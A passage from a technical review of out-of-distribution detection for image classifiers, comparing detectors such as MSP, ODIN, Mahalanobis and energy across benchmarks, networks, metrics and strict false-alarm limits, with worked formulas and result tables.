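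Fitting on more varied outliers reduces the inflation. With distances in class order on ImageNet, the AUROC on a new dataset rose from 84.8 percent after fitting on one other OOD dataset to 90.1 percent after fitting on four. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 67.0 percent with one to 76.1 percent with five. The inflation was still falling when all the available datasets had been used, so we can't tell from these benchmarks how far a larger collection would reduce it.

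### A single constant is different

Most recent papers use a milder form of tuning than the within protocol. The OpenOOD benchmark designates one OOD dataset for validation, and researchers choose their constants on it before testing on all the datasets. Lee and Kang imitated this with MahaVar's constant $\alpha$ and found no inflation. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 89.40 percent when they chose $\alpha$ on the validation dataset and 89.41 percent when they chose it on the other test datasets. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.74 and 80.73 percent.

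Choosing that constant separately for each test dataset inflated the results by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, so the source of the tuning data matters even when only one constant is tuned.

The comparison has a small flaw, because the designated datasets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100, are also among the test datasets. One of the five ImageNet results and one of the six CIFAR-100 results are therefore not tests on new data. The tuning also achieved little, since VarRatio, which has no constant to tune, was only 0.3 points behind on ImageNet and was 0.1 points ahead on CIFAR-100. The result suggests that tuning one constant in one score is acceptable, but it doesn't justify fitting a separate weight for each layer.

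Detectors with other settings can be much more sensitive to the choice of tuning outliers. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several recent detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD. Miss rates varied enough between tuning datasets to change which detector performed best.

One proposal is to make the outliers from the training data. An engineer removes some classes at random, trains a new copy of the network on the rest, and treats images of the removed classes as out-of-distribution. After repeating this with other random choices, the engineer picks the detector settings that work best on average and applies them to the original network. The method also chooses how many classes to remove, using freshly drawn images from the same simulations.

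Mondal and colleagues compared their method with tuning on random noise and on adversarially altered images. Their method did consistently better for detectors with many settings, but all the approaches performed about the same for detectors with few settings. Their method takes considerable computation because each random choice of classes requires training another network.

Lee and Kang tried the same method for choosing $\alpha$ on CIFAR-100. The chosen value varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes they removed, and the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio. This fits Mondal and colleagues' finding that the method helps little when there are few settings to choose. Removed classes also come from the same collection as the normal images, so they may represent unfamiliar objects well but not, for instance, images from a faulty camera.

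### What the learnability theorems prove

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no method can learn to detect every kind of OOD input from normal data alone, but they identify conditions under which it is possible.

In their setting, an algorithm receives $n$ labelled normal examples and no OOD examples. It returns a rule $h$ that either assigns an input to a known class or flags it. If a share $\alpha$ of future inputs are OOD, the expected loss of the rule is

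$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are its losses on normal and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected loss approaches that of the best available rule as $n$ grows. The same guarantee must cover every pair of normal and OOD distributions under consideration, and every value of $\alpha$.

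If any pair of normal and OOD distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available rules flag the same inputs. The difficulty comes from pairs that overlap. Suppose 20 percent of normal inputs and 50 percent of OOD inputs fall in a region where nothing distinguishes them. Flagging the whole region gives a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and accepting it misses 50 percent of OOD inputs. If 10 percent of all inputs are OOD, accepting is better, with an overall error of 5 percent instead of 18. If half are OOD, flagging is better, with an overall error of 10 percent instead of 25. The normal examples contain no information about $\alpha$, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both cases.

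A fixed false-alarm limit settles this trade-off in advance, but the best choice of which normal inputs to wrongly flag still depends on where the OOD inputs fall. A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

Fang and colleagues prove in a 2022 paper that, even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable under three assumptions: every input has at least one available rule that flags it; there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept; and the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible.

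*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result by showing that detection is not always learnable even when the rules are unrestricted and the number of examples needed can depend on the distribution. Any finite set of normal examples is consistent with infinitely many normal distributions, and the OOD inputs may lie in the gaps between the examples.

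The theorems concern algorithms that receive no OOD data, but they can also apply to a detector tuned on a fixed outlier dataset. They apply if the choice of dataset doesn't depend on which inputs will arrive later, because the dataset is then part of the algorithm. They don't apply to a detector tuned on the test source, because that tuning gives the algorithm information about the distribution it will face.

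The positive results need stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues prove that, for large enough fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The same holds for detectors that apply MSP, temperature-scaled softmax or energy to such networks. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR images, so a guarantee that holds as $n$ grows without limit is of little practical use.

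Far-OOD detection is more promising. If every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible normal input, a detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the normal distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable in this case. If the normal inputs also lie in a region of limited size, one upper bound on the number of examples needed holds for all such distributions. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind.

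Near-OOD inputs may well overlap with normal ones, or lie so close to them that no useful $\tau$ exists. Fang and colleagues conclude that near-OOD detection may not be learnable, and leave open the conditions under which it is feasible.

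## How test data, network and metric change the ranking

Even if nobody tunes a detector on OOD images, the best choice still depends on the test data, the amount of training data, the network and the metric. *No True State-of-the-Art?* compares MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score with settings that the researchers fixed in advance. ODIN had a temperature of 1,000 and no perturbation, and the Mahalanobis score used only the penultimate features. The researchers trained 34-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested them on seven OOD datasets, which gave 16 usable pairs of normal and OOD data. They then repeated everything with a tenth of the training images. The table counts the pairs in which one detector had the higher AUROC:

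| Comparison | All training data | 10 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

With all the training data, MSP beat the Mahalanobis score only for the CIFAR-100 network, on images from CIFAR-10 and from STL-10, which has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10. With a tenth of the data, the ranking of ODIN and the Mahalanobis score reversed. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few images. But the networks also became much less accurate, falling from 79 to 37 percent on CIFAR-100, so the covariance estimate may not be the only cause.

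A count of wins does not show how large they were. With little data, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on only three pairs, but two of those wins were large. With SVHN digits as the out-of-distribution data, its AUROC was 89.7 percent to ODIN's 55.5 on the CIFAR-10 network, and 82.3 to 52.8 on the CIFAR-100 network. With SVHN as the normal data and the full training set, the three detectors were never more than 1.2 points apart.

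Two toy datasets show why neither confidence scores nor distance scores can be best on all data. In the first, two known classes and a group of OOD points lie along a line, with the OOD points beyond the second class. The OOD points are farther from the boundary between the classes than any normal point, so a linear classifier is most confident about them. MSP therefore has an AUROC of 0 percent, while the distance to the nearest training point reaches 100 percent. In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray training points. Here MSP reaches 100 percent and the nearest-point distance only 32.5 percent. Averaging the distance over all the training points of a class raises the AUROC back to 100 percent, so the weakness in this example is specific to nearest-point distances.

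### Resized images that give themselves away

Six of those 16 pairs use shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN images that Liang and colleagues released with ODIN. *CSI* (2020), which proposes training detectors by contrasting images with altered copies of themselves, reports that faulty resizing left artefacts in these images. A detector can pick them out from simple statistics of the input, without recognizing anything in the picture. The researchers made corrected versions and tested on both. All the networks below are ResNet-18s with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and the figures are AUROCs:

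| Detector | LSUN, released → corrected | ImageNet, released → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with MSP | 90.7% → 87.5% | 88.3% → 87.4% |
| Predicting rotations and shifts | 92.8% → 81.6% | 94.2% → 86.7% |
| CSI, trained without labels | 97.5% → 90.3% | 97.6% → 93.3% |
| CSI, trained with labels | 96.3% → 92.1% | 96.2% → 92.4% |

The artefacts made every detector look better, so published miss rates on these images are probably too low. The artefacts also changed the ranking. The detector that learns to recognize how an image has been rotated or shifted beat MSP on both released datasets but lost to it on both corrected ones.

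In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, the Mahalanobis score with the full training data beat both MSP and ODIN on all six pairs that used the released images. On the other ten pairs, it beat MSP on eight and ODIN on only six. The artefacts may not explain this difference, but without those first six pairs the Mahalanobis score's lead over ODIN is much less convincing. The objection concerns only the resized images, so it does not apply to ODIN's best-known result, which is on cropped TinyImageNet images.

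### Known objects among the unknown

ImageNet's OOD test sets have a different fault. Some of their images contain objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes detectors look worse than they are. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets for such objects, and counted an image as a normal input if one appeared anywhere in it.

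| OOD test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the labels. For example, Places has a "hayfield" category and ImageNet has a class for hay. The rest comes from objects that happen to appear in an image, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

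A short calculation shows how much damage this can do. Let $c$ be the share of known objects in the test set, $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate and $m$ the true miss rate. If the mislabelled images get the same scores as other normal images, the benchmark reports a miss rate of

$$c\,(1-\alpha) + (1-c)\,m$$

With $c$ at 57 percent and $\alpha$ at 5 percent, a perfect detector appears to miss 54 percent of the OOD images. Detectors that actually miss 10 and 30 percent appear to miss 58 and 67 percent, so contamination also narrows the measured gap between good and bad detectors.

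Bitterwolf and colleagues measured both effects on a ViT. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the miss rate by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. For Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

Contamination can even give the weaker network the better score. One test image shows a flying fox in front of some oranges, and ImageNet has a class for oranges but not for flying foxes. The ViT recognized the oranges and accepted the image, which the benchmark counts as a miss. A ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it raised an alarm, which the benchmark counts as a success. Whether this image is contamination depends on the definition of out-of-distribution, since an operator might want an alarm for the flying fox, whereas the hayfields are a labelling error.

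CIFAR has the same problem on a smaller scale. Fort and colleagues found a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer among the CIFAR-10 images that their CIFAR-100 detector scored as most normal. CIFAR-100 has classes for foxes and kangaroos. Some of CIFAR-10's automobiles are vans, which also appear in CIFAR-100 under "bus".

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Results vary greatly between classes. The best detector they tested, a ViT with the Mahalanobis score, missed 98 percent of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often took for sea lions, and 84 percent of the doughnuts, which it took for bagels. The fur seals can be recognized, since a ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a class for them, labelled 92 percent correctly.

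### Classes that the network has already seen

Most strong classifiers now start from a network that someone has pretrained on a large image collection, and this collection may contain the classes that a benchmark treats as unknown. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested the effect directly. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, retrained only the last layer on CIFAR, and used new photographs of ImageNet classes as OOD data. These are their results for MSP with CIFAR-100 as the normal data:

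| Network and pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, ImageNet classes | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 73.8% | 80.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo v2) | 71.9% | 49.2% | 69.2% |
| ViT-S, with labels | 75.7% | 89.5% | 75.7% |
| ViT-S, without labels (iBOT) | 78.5% | 55.5% | 74.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on whether the pretraining used labels. A network pretrained on the "unknown" classes with labels detects them better than it would detect something truly new. If it saw them without labels, it detects them worse, in one case no better than chance. Miyai and colleagues explain that labelled pretraining pulls each class into a compact cluster, which tends to stay outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to the normal classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the images of a class scattered, so many fall inside those regions.

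The contrast between the two OOD columns is only rough evidence, because CIFAR-10 images are smaller than ImageNet's and differ in other ways. The gap between networks on the same images is clear, though, and accuracy doesn't explain it, since the more accurate ViT was far worse at detection. The choice of score also matters. With DICE, a score that uses only the most important weights of the last layer, a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels with SwAV improved from 71.7 to 96.7 percent on the ImageNet classes. The MoCo v2 network reached only 63.7 percent.

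The effect is less clear in networks whose other layers also adapt to the normal data. Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO's classes by whether ImageNet-21k contains them and saw no substantial difference in how much pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped. In their results, however, the difference seems to depend on the score. Across seven network designs tested with and without this pretraining, it reduced MSP's average miss rate at 5 percent false alarms by 7 points on classes missing from ImageNet-21k and by 14 points on classes included in it. For the Mahalanobis score, the reductions were 21 and 13 points. This is weak evidence because the two groups contain only 9 and 55 classes and differ in difficulty, but it does not support the idea that overlap explains all of pretraining's benefit for detection.

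### Near, far and trivially easy

Large gains on far-OOD data often shrink to almost nothing on near-OOD data, as those of ReAct and ASH did on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. In 2021, Fort and colleagues seemed to have nearly closed the gap between near and far. Their combined ViT and ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet-21k with labels, gave the results below with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. The last two columns show how many normal images each detector must flag to catch 95 percent of the OOD images:

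| OOD data | AUROC, Mahalanobis | False alarms, Mahalanobis | False alarms, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 18.7% | 37.7% |
| Places365 | 94.0% | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| SVHN | 97.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Textures | 99.0% | 4.3% | 17.3% |

With an AUROC of 96 percent, catching nearly all the CIFAR-10 images still meant flagging almost one normal image in five. Pretraining raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 64.8 to 77.5 percent on DNA from unseen bacteria, another near-OOD task. Catching 95 percent of the unfamiliar sequences still meant flagging 68 percent of the normal ones.

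Results on harder data have improved. In 2025, Müller and Hein used Mahalanobis++ with a large pretrained ConvNeXtV2 to reduce the miss rate on NINCO to 18.4 percent at 5 percent false alarms, the best result at the time. Small networks trained from scratch have improved much less. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD data, plain MSP still beat VarRatio, Lee and Kang's 2026 score.

Images further from the known classes are not always easier to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple synthetic images, such as a camera might produce when something blocks the lens. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis score missed every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP detected them all. Comparing the two scores only on photographs would not have revealed this failure. Rescaling the features to unit length largely fixes it.

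### A different winner for each network

Bitterwolf and colleagues' results also show how much the ranking depends on the classifier. This table gives average miss rates at 5 percent false alarms on the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21k contains:

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy with ReAct | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained | 51.1% | 37.2% | 38.1% | 26.8% | 30.2% |
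| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 48.6% | 38.2% | 35.3% | 66.5% | 55.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7, "noisy student" | 61.8% | 54.2% | 61.1% | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 63.2% | 69.7% | 85.1% | 66.8% | 61.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 71.8% | 73.9% | 97.9% | 87.3% | 70.0% |

The Mahalanobis score is the best of the five for the ViT and the worst for the SwinV2. ReAct is the best for the SwinV2 but misses nearly all out-of-distribution inputs with the ResNet-50. If a paper tested only one of these networks, its ranking would depend heavily on which one it used. Across all of NINCO, the relative Mahalanobis distance was among the few scores that beat MSP fairly consistently, although it was rarely the best by much.

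Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern behind such reversals. They tested their 22 scores on a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned ViT. The normal data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained the VGG-13 in three ways: with the usual loss and an extra output that learns to predict confidence, with a loss that gives the network hints in exchange for lower confidence, and with a loss that lets it commit to an answer or abstain.

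They also sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far, instead of the usual near and far. To do this, they used CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, to turn every image into a list of numbers. From these numbers they computed four measures of distance between each OOD dataset and the normal data, and a clustering algorithm used the distances to group the datasets. The groups therefore don't depend on how well any of the 22 detectors did. SVHN was mid for the CIFAR networks and far for TinyImageNet.

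For the comparison itself, they ranked the scores within each combination of OOD dataset, normal data, training method and metric. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, pairwise tests find the scores that are statistically tied with the winner and with one another. The leading groups were:

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
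| Wrong answers on normal images | MSP and other softmax scores | MSP and other softmax scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No clear family |
| Mid-OOD | Closeness to class means or class boundaries; energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | Closeness to class means, boundaries or training images | Scores based on what a simple model of normal features leaves unexplained |

The broad pattern for the VGG-13 was the same under all three training methods, but the best detectors changed. Training with bets, for example, moved the Mahalanobis score into the leading group on far-OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the difference between the two networks to neural collapse. They also cite Krumpl and colleagues, who compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training recipe and also found that no detector was best for all of them.

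The test data also have weaknesses. The six OOD datasets include resized LSUN images and Textures, and "near" means the nearest of these six, which is an easier test than telling doughnuts from bagels. The pairwise tests have no correction for the large number of comparisons. A correction would keep every score in its leading group but could add others, so being left out of the table is weaker evidence than being listed in it.

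### When wrong answers count as failures

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't rank the scores by AUROC. They used two risk-coverage metrics, which describe how many failures a system lets through as it accepts more inputs. Sort $n$ inputs from the most trusted to the least, and let $e_k$ be the number of failures among the first $k$. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and its generalized version (AUGRC) are roughly

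$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{k}, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{n}$$

and lower values are better. AURC reacts strongly to a single failure near the top of the list, because $k$ is small there. AUGRC divides by all the inputs, which removes this effect.

Every OOD input counts as a failure, and so, in the usual form of these metrics, does every normal input that the classifier gets wrong. That favours simple confidence. Take three normal images with correct labels (C), one normal image with a wrong label (W) and two OOD images (O):

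| Score | Order, most trusted first | AUROC for OOD | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | C C C O W O | 87.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Distance | C C W C O O | 100% | 24.7% | 19.4% |

The distance score separates normal from OOD images perfectly, yet the confidence score does better on both risk metrics because it rates the wrong answer as less trustworthy. These metrics suit an alarm meant to prevent wrong answers of every kind, but not a detector that should flag unfamiliar inputs and leave normal ones alone.

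Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid the bias by leaving misclassified normal images out of their OOD tests. In the example, both orders then become C C C O O, and the two scores tie. But the test no longer counts the misclassified normal image that the confidence score would flag before one of the OOD images, so leaving it out still favours the confidence score a little.

The choice of metric mattered less to their results than the choice of network. When they switched from AUGRC to the miss rate at 5 percent false alarms, the score that had won under AUGRC stayed in the leading group in 83 percent of 48 cases. The leading groups grew from an average of 2.5 scores to 4.1, so the switch mostly produced more ties. They didn't repeat the test at 1 percent false alarms.

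### Chest X-rays

A detector's success on standard benchmarks may be a poor predictor of its performance in a specialized use. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, then on two chest X-ray tasks. In one, the classifier distinguished enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, and the OOD scans showed fractures. In the other, it distinguished lung opacity from fluid around the lungs, and the OOD scans showed fractures or pneumonia.

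| Method | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, fractures | AUROC, fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.9% | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| ODIN | 96.4% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| ODIN, temperature only | 95.1% | 67.8% | 44.4% |
| ODIN, perturbation only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 86.5% |

The Mahalanobis score ranked first on SVHN but last on the fracture task. In a plot of the features, the CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters with the digits outside them, while the fracture scans overlapped heavily with both known conditions. Berger and colleagues suspected that the network's much larger number of activations caused the drop, but reducing that number didn't help.

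ODIN's lead came entirely from the perturbation. Both X-ray classifiers have two classes, so temperature alone can't change how images rank. On the fracture task, results with and without temperature scaling are identical. The 1.4-point difference on the other task must have another cause, perhaps the rounding of nearly equal probabilities.

These results don't show that ODIN is the best detector for medical images in general. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite two other medical benchmarks. In one, by Bungert and colleagues, no score beat MSP across all sources of failure. In the other, OpenMIBOOD, feature-based scores performed best.

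### What a fair comparison has to state

Yang and colleagues say that the application should determine what counts as the normal distribution. A comparison should therefore begin by defining it, including whether a picture with both a known and an unknown object is normal. It should also state:

- The network's design, training recipe and accuracy, and what it saw in pretraining, with or without labels. Results from several networks are worth far more than results from one.
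- How many normal images the researchers used to train the network and fit the detector, and whether misclassified normal images stayed in the test.
- Where the OOD images came from, how the researchers resized them, and whether anyone checked them for known classes.
- Which data determined the detector's settings. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, recommend splitting OOD data by class, so that no class appears in both tuning and testing, and repeating the test with different splits, because results can vary considerably even within one dataset.
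- The miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate, alongside the AUROC. Bitterwolf and colleagues also ask for separate results for each OOD class, since an average can hide a detector that misses nearly every fur seal.

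## Detection when only 1 percent of normal inputs may be flagged

Under a 1 percent limit on false alarms, only the far left edge of the ROC curve matters, while the AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100 percent. Detection rates at false-alarm rates below 1 percent can change the AUROC by at most one percentage point. A detector with an AUROC of 99 percent could therefore detect no out-of-distribution inputs under a 1 percent limit, and one with an AUROC of 90 percent could detect anywhere from 0 to 91 percent of them.

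Real detectors are rarely that extreme. To estimate the typical detection rate for a given AUROC when 1 percent of normal inputs are flagged, we must assume a distribution for the scores.

### Converting an AUROC into a detection rate

Suppose the anomaly scores of normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of OOD inputs follow one with mean $d$ and the same standard deviation. Let $z$ be the threshold that normal scores exceed at the permitted false-alarm rate. It is 1.645 for 5 percent and 2.326 for 1 percent. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the detection rate is

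$$P(S_{\text{ood}} \ge z) = \Phi(d - z)$$

For the AUROC, draw one input of each kind. The difference between their scores has mean $d$ and variance $1 + 1 = 2$, so the OOD input scores higher with probability

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{ood}} - S_{\text{id}} > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

The second formula turns an AUROC into $d$, and the first turns $d$ into a detection rate. An AUROC of 95 percent gives $d = 1.645 \times \sqrt 2 = 2.326$, which is also the threshold for 1 percent false alarms. The threshold then falls on the average OOD score, so the detector catches half of the OOD inputs.

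| AUROC | $d$ | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% | Detected at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 99% | 3.29 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Under this model, a detector needs an AUROC of 99.5 percent to catch 90 percent of OOD inputs at 1 percent false alarms, and 99.95 percent to catch 99 percent of them. Small differences near the top of the AUROC scale therefore correspond to large differences in detection rate.

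The two meanings of FPR95 also give the same value in this model. The miss rate at 5 percent false alarms and the false-alarm rate at 5 percent misses are both $\Phi(1.645 - d)$. With real scores the two rates usually differ, because normal and OOD scores seldom have the same spread.

### Two ROC curves that cross

If the OOD scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ instead of 1, the formulas become

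$$\text{detection} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d-z}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Take two invented detectors. The first has $d = 1.81$ and $\sigma = 1$, and the second has $d = 2.63$ and $\sigma = 2$:

| False-alarm rate | Detected, $\sigma = 1$ | Detected, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 56% |
| 5% | 57% | 69% |
| 16% | 79% | 79% |
| 50% | 97% | 91% |
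| AUROC | 90% | 88% |

The ROC curve for $\sigma = 2$ rises steeply at the left edge and then flattens. The other curve starts lower, crosses it at a false-alarm rate of 16 percent, and stays above it until they meet at the right-hand corner. The $\sigma = 2$ detector has the wider spread, so it gives some OOD inputs extreme scores and others scores similar to those of normal inputs. It catches nearly twice as many OOD inputs under a 1 percent limit, even though the other detector has the higher AUROC.

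Paplhám and colleagues point out that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio between OOD and normal inputs gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. So if two detectors' curves cross, each detector is below the optimum at some false-alarm rates and has room for improvement there.

Real detectors' curves also cross, as in Liu and colleagues' results for energy and MSP on SVHN and Textures. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, compares AUROC with the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection. The same detector ranked best on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. However, 95 percent detection is at the opposite end of the curve from a 1 percent false-alarm limit.

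### 22 detectors on a sorting machine

The most extensive measurements at the 1 percent limit come from food sorting, where a false alarm throws away good food and a miss lets a foreign object through. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed small objects falling through a prototype industrial sorting machine, always against the same blue background. They collected 3.1 million images in 444 classes, 387 of food and 57 of other things such as glass and stones.

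They argue that rejecting 5 percent of good material is typically unacceptable in practice, and propose FPR99, the miss rate at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, as an additional measure. Out of a million good almonds, a 5 percent false-alarm rate means discarding 50,000, compared with 10,000 at 1 percent.

The dataset has four classification tasks:

| Task | Known classes | Normal test images | Near-OOD classes |
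|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 2,700 | 380 |
| Wheat | 12 | 23,700 | 375 |
| Kernels | 29 | 104,400 | 358 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 97,200 | 63 |

Near-OOD images show foods outside the task's known classes, and far-OOD images show 51 classes of non-food objects. Two further categories should be easier to detect. "Extreme" images come from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, and "synthetic" images include noise, plain colours and other patterns that a faulty camera might produce.

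For each task, Krumpl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer, three times each, and applied 22 post-hoc detectors to all 24 networks. The networks classified 93 to 96 percent of normal test images correctly. Here are the detection rates for 13 of the detectors, averaged over all the networks and the four OOD categories:

| Detector | AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% |
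|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 95.5% | 86% | 77% |
| ATS | 89.5% | 68% | 57% |
| ViM | 93.1% | 73% | 55% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 86.5% | 65% | 51% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.0% | 68% | 51% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.8% | 71% | 51% |
| ODIN | 86.5% | 66% | 51% |
| ReAct | 82.9% | 48% | 29% |
| Energy | 75.2% | 46% | 29% |
| OpenMax | 91.3% | 68% | 29% |
| Maximum logit | 75.5% | 46% | 28% |
| MSP after temperature scaling | 81.6% | 41% | 23% |
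| MSP | 81.1% | 38% | 19% |

Three of these methods are new in this section. ATS (adaptive temperature scaling) chooses a temperature for each image based on its activations in intermediate layers. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of variation in normal inputs. OpenMax adjusts an image's logits according to how far they are from the typical logits of each class, and adds a probability for "unknown".

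Tightening the false-alarm limit from 5 to 1 percent halved MSP's detection rate but reduced the Gram detector's by only about a tenth. Detectors that use the network's features mostly did better than those that use only its output. MSP ranked 12th of the 22 detectors by AUROC but 20th at 1 percent false alarms. Energy's AUROC was six points lower than MSP's, but at 1 percent false alarms it caught 29 percent of OOD images, compared with 19 percent for MSP.

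The networks' errors on normal images probably explain part of MSP's poor detection. The networks mislabelled 4 to 7 percent of the normal test images, so a detector that may flag only 1 percent must accept most of these, along with OOD images of similar confidence. This happened even though the networks were well calibrated, with an average calibration error between 0.4 and 4.8 percent.

### The near-OOD results

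The averages hide large differences between categories. At 1 percent false alarms, the Gram detector caught all the extreme images and 98 percent of the synthetic ones, but 63 percent of the far-OOD objects and only 45 percent of the near-OOD ones. Near-OOD foods are the hardest category for most detectors. The next table compares the measured rates with those that the equal-variance Gaussian model predicts from each detector's AUROC:

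| Detector, near-OOD | AUROC | 5% false alarms: model → measured | 1% false alarms: model → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 88.1% | 51% → 64% | 26% → 45% |
| ODIN | 83.8% | 40% → 52% | 18% → 34% |
| Mahalanobis | 82.3% | 37% → 52% | 16% → 32% |
| Energy | 77.6% | 28% → 40% | 10% → 21% |
| OpenMax | 86.5% | 47% → 56% | 22% → 20% |
| MSP | 79.9% | 32% → 31% | 13% → 12% |

The model fits MSP almost exactly, but for most of the other detectors it predicts far too few detections at the 1 percent limit. Some of that gap must come from averaging. In the model, the detection rate rises faster and faster as the AUROC approaches 100 percent, so an easy task raises the average detection rate more than a hard one lowers it. This explanation fits the Mahalanobis score's results at 1 percent, which varied between networks with a standard deviation of 27 points, compared with 7 for MSP.

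With 5 percent false alarms, OpenMax caught 56 percent of near-OOD images, slightly more than the Mahalanobis score's 52 percent. With 1 percent, it caught only 20 percent, compared with 32 percent for the Mahalanobis score. It fell from third to thirteenth among the 22 detectors, although it had the second-highest near-OOD AUROC. Its detection rate at 1 percent was below the model's prediction, which averaging can't explain, because under the model averaging only raises detection. The cause is probably a small group of normal images with very high OpenMax scores. A 5 percent limit allows these images to be flagged, but a 1 percent limit requires a threshold higher than many of their scores.

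The fall was steepest on Kernels and Food-grade, the two tasks with the most classes, where OpenMax's average miss rate more than doubled when the false-alarm limit tightened from 5 to 1 percent. An operator could not have foreseen this from OpenMax's AUROC or its result at 5 percent.

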